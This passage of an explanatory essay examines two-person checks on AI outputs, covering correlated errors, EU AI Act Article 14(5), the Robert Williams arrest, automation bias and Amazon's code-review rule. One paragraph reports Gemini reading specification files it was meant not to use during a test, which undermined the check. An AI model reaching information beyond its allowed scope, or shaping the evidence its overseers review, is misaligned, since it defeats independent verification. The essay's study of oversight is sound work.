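Giving the second model a different task can help in a similar way. If the first model judges whether an invoice looks genuine, the second might only copy out the account number so that software can compare it with the one on file. The second model could still misread a digit, but that mistake has little to do with why the first model accepted a forged invoice. The second model is most likely to repeat the first one's error if it is asked the same question in the same words.

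### Where separate evidence runs out

All of this assumes that the second approver sees evidence the AI has not shaped. Many firms will want an AI to assemble the case file too, because searching emails and attachments takes time. If the tool leaves out a supplier's message confirming that its account number has not changed, the owner can read the whole file and never know. She then has the same problem as the Bybit signers, even if nobody meant to deceive her. During the false alarms, officers checked the satellites' raw data rather than another report from NORAD's computer. The owner likewise needs to check the firm's inbox and ledger herself, at least for a random sample of cases, and compare them with the tool's file.

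Separation can also fail without anyone noticing. In Zietsman's third experiment, Gemini turned out to be reading the specification files on the computer before it answered, so Zietsman had to repeat the test with its access to them blocked. A firm that uses a second AI should restrict what that AI can open, because an AI that is only told to ignore the first model's answer can still read it.

Original documents are not always enough either, because a forged invoice is an original document, and a good one may fool the tool and the owner for the same reason. If 2% of bad payments would fool both in this way, and the two make otherwise unrelated errors, the share of bad payments that gets past both rises from 1.45% to about 3%. Only evidence from outside the file, such as a call to the supplier on a number the firm already had, can reduce that 2%.

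The problem is harder when the second approver cannot judge the matter unaided. Suppose the tool advises the firm that a contract is valid under Colombian law, and the owner is not a lawyer. Working from the contract alone, she might do no better than a coin flip, for which the earlier table gives 7.25%. That is worse than if she read the recommendation, and she would also refuse half of the sound advice.

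Showing the approver a second AI's answer would not enable her to judge whether that answer is correct. No model that Manrique and colleagues tested scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on written answers to legal questions, and the models whose answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct. About half of the laws the models cited were wrong or did not exist. The models had to answer from memory, so tools that can search legal databases might do better.

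The owner could still do part of the job. She can look up whether a cited law exists, and she knows whether the facts in the advice match what the firm agreed with the other side, so her refusal on either ground would be meaningful. A lawyer who has not seen the tool's answer should judge whether the law applies.

For some questions, there is no separate evidence to give a second approver. If a tool predicts that a currency will fall next month, the owner can read the same economic figures but can't yet check the outcome. A second person may reason differently from the same facts, which helps, but much less than a new fact would. The firm could wait for more evidence or begin with a sum it can afford to lose. When it can do neither, two approvals show only that two people were willing to take the risk, and the firm should set its limits as if only one person had reviewed the prediction.

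## Rules that already require two people to confirm an AI's output

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires two people to confirm the output of AI systems that identify people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits. Some employers have reportedly adopted a similar rule for code written with AI.

### Article 14(5) clause by clause

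The Act divides its requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act or decide on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The provider has to build this check into the system or specify how the deployer should carry it out. For example, a shop's software might alert the guards only after two trained employees had each confirmed the match.

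The rule covers only "remote biometric identification". Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system falls into this category if its purpose is to identify people, it does so without their active involvement, and it compares their biometric data with a reference database. A stadium system that searches a database for the faces of people filmed fighting meets all three conditions. Unlocking a phone doesn't, because the software only checks that the user is who they claim to be. The Commission also excludes a camera at the stadium gate that looks for banned fans, because people actively step in front of it, though a false match there could still turn away an innocent person.

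Article 14's two-person rule also doesn't cover most AI advice with serious consequences. Systems used in hiring, education or access to essential services can also be high-risk, and people must be able to oversee them, but the article doesn't require two people to confirm their recommendations.

The rule also exempts uses of AI in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers two-person verification disproportionate. A police force must follow the rule unless such a law exempts it.

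None of this applies yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox reported in May that the EU had agreed in principle to delay it until 2 December 2027. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, noted that the delay would happen only if an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect before the original date. It did, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July includes the amendments.

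### What does "separately" mean?

"Separately" could simply mean that each person records their own confirmation. It could also mean that neither knows what the other decided, or that they work from different evidence.

The Act's explanatory preamble suggests that the rule is easy to meet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the rule exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified. But the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically.

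The Commission may give a fuller answer later. According to Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the draft guidelines it released on 19 May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that further guidelines will cover how to meet the requirements. They also state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

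The article improves on a missile crew's procedure because the two people must verify the identification itself, not just that it came from the right machine. It also requires them to have competence and authority, which are among the conditions for a useful second check. However, it doesn't expressly require separate evidence. Two employees could apparently comply by comparing the same surveillance image with the same database photograph and each deciding that the faces match.

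This is a particular weakness with faces, because the software selects people who resemble the offender. Suppose the offender is missing from a database of one million people, and one person in 10,000 looks enough like him to fool a careful observer. The database then contains about 100 such people, and good software will probably return one of them. Two reviewers who would almost never confuse the offender with a random stranger may therefore both accept most of the wrong matches they see.

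There is still a reasonable case for the rule as drafted. Security staff at a stadium may have nothing except the footage and the database. If the rule required other evidence, they might be unable to act on a clear match, or might start investigating an innocent person's movements. A second trained observer can also catch the mistakes of a hasty or careless first one, and the rule prevents a deployer from acting on a match that nobody has examined. These are good arguments for treating two observers as a minimum, but they are less convincing when other evidence is easy to get and the next step is an arrest.

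### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Face-recognition software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match for a man in the security video, ABC News reports in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. In January 2020 police arrested him at home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times.

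Police held a line-up and a magistrate judge approved a warrant before Williams was arrested. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* blames every wrongful arrest involving this technology in Detroit on line-ups that police held solely because of a match. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the judge by omitting information from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. This remains an allegation because the city settled, and the ACLU's lawyers represented Williams. If it is true, the judge's approval added little protection, because the judge depended on the detective's account.

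In a photo line-up, a witness tries to pick out the offender from several photographs. The digital rights group EFF criticises line-ups held straight after a face-recognition search, because the software finds people who look like the offender.

As an invented example, suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect out of six photographs 80% of the time. If the police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, a witness who guesses will pick him about 17% of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by nearly five. But if software chose the innocent man because he resembles the offender, the witness might pick him 60% of the time, and a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.3. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, a pick raises the probability of guilt to 83% in the first case but only 57% in the second.

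Under a June 2024 settlement, described in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result or a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up based on a match alone; according to the ACLU of Michigan, they first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. Face-recognition examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a search less reliable. The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

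Detroit's terms concern the evidence needed for an arrest, while Article 14(5) concerns how many people must confirm a match. Had the European rule applied in Detroit, two trained officers might have rejected the match because the surveillance photographs were blurry, or they might have seen the resemblance, confirmed the match and arrested Williams. The settlement would not allow an arrest on their confirmation alone, however many colleagues agreed.

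Under the Detroit approach, a detective who already believes the match may give too much weight to a minor fact, such as the suspect living near the shop. A colleague who hasn't seen the match could assess that evidence more fairly. The ACLU expects the settlement to make wrongful arrests less likely, but the agreement itself is not evidence that it has.

### Can the law require people to resist automation bias?

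The AI Act also addresses automation bias. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough, and they fear that providers will simply add a warning to the instructions. The cockpit experiments support their doubt, since students who had learned about the bias still followed many wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and the working environment. They think the Act can be read as giving deployers a similar duty.

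Their main legal argument is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should take measures that actually reduce the bias. They don't apply this to the two-person rule, but the reasoning seems to apply there too. If two people almost always confirm whatever the system shows them, a court could find that they haven't verified anything, even if both names are in the log.

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, about a credit score, the Court of Justice asked whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that if it was, the decision can count as automated even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Adding a second person who relies on the same score would presumably not change that.

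Proving that bias affected a particular decision is much harder. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single mistake rarely shows bias, and that recreating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and the records. For example, two confirmations recorded a few seconds apart would look suspicious.

Regulators could test the arrangement before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators could use a checklist to establish that two people confirmed each match, or run an experiment that plants wrong matches in their work, like the test invoices. The experiment should also include correct matches, because Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to prevent bias can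 lead people to reject good output.

### Senior sign-off on code at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had written to staff about new safeguards, including a requirement for more senior engineers to approve changes made with AI. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times, the requirement covers junior and mid-level engineers. This is a maker-checker rule, with the senior engineer as the checker.

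According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame. It said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. If an AI tool supplied that information, the problem was bad AI advice. A senior engineer reviewing the code could easily miss the error, because the code might do exactly what the junior engineer intended. To catch it, the senior engineer would also have to ask why the change was needed and check the answer against another source.

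The rule also has a practical weakness, because it applies only to changes made with AI and somebody has to know which ones those are. If engineers must declare their own AI use, those in a hurry have a reason not to declare it.

### What happens when there is too much to review

A rule like Amazon's could soon cover nearly all of a company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

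The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how reviewing changed over the study.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

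By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human review. About half had only silent approvals, in which a reviewer agreed without writing anything. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before while commenting on no more changes each month, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from their first human review to acceptance.

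Quality did not obviously decline. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the human reviews that were dropped had caught few problems, or the automated reviews caught as many. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied only one company, which had unusually large AI budgets.

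Requiring two human reviewers for every change would have doubled the review load again, to about four times its original level. The reviewers were already approving more changes without comment, so many of the extra approvals would probably have had no comments either.

### Which outputs justify two people?

He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and monitoring which code people no longer read. A firm can likewise decide in advance when to require a second approver.

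The invoice example gives a rough way to do this. In the earlier calculation, a second approver was worthwhile if a bad payment would lose the firm more than about 1,040, ignoring the cost of her time. If her time costs 5 per recommendation and she sees only those the first approver accepted, the threshold rises to about 6,300.

The firm can lower it by choosing which recommendations she sees. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 recommendations involve a new or changed account number, including 9 of the 10 bad ones. The table assumes that the approvers judge both kinds equally well.

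| What the second approver checks | Recommendations | Bad ones | Worthwhile if a bad payment loses more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 | 6,300 |
| New or changed account numbers | 200 | 9 | 1,350 |
| All the others | 800 | 1 | 50,000 |

If a typical bad payment loses 5,000, checking everything costs more than it saves, but checking the 200 is clearly worthwhile. Ordinary software, not the AI tool, should select those 200.

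Whether people can undo a mistake matters as much as how likely the mistake is. A company can often reverse a bad code change within minutes, so a minor change may need only one reviewer, or none. A change that could stop every customer from checking out deserves two. Nobody can give Williams back his 30 hours in custody, and police can spend far longer on each match than a reviewer can spend on each line of code. The case for checking every match that could lead to an arrest would therefore be strong even under a wide definition of remote biometric identification.

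If a two-person rule covers more outputs than the staff can check properly, the organisation has to hire more reviewers or act on fewer outputs. Otherwise the reviewers will probably keep up by approving outputs they haven't read.
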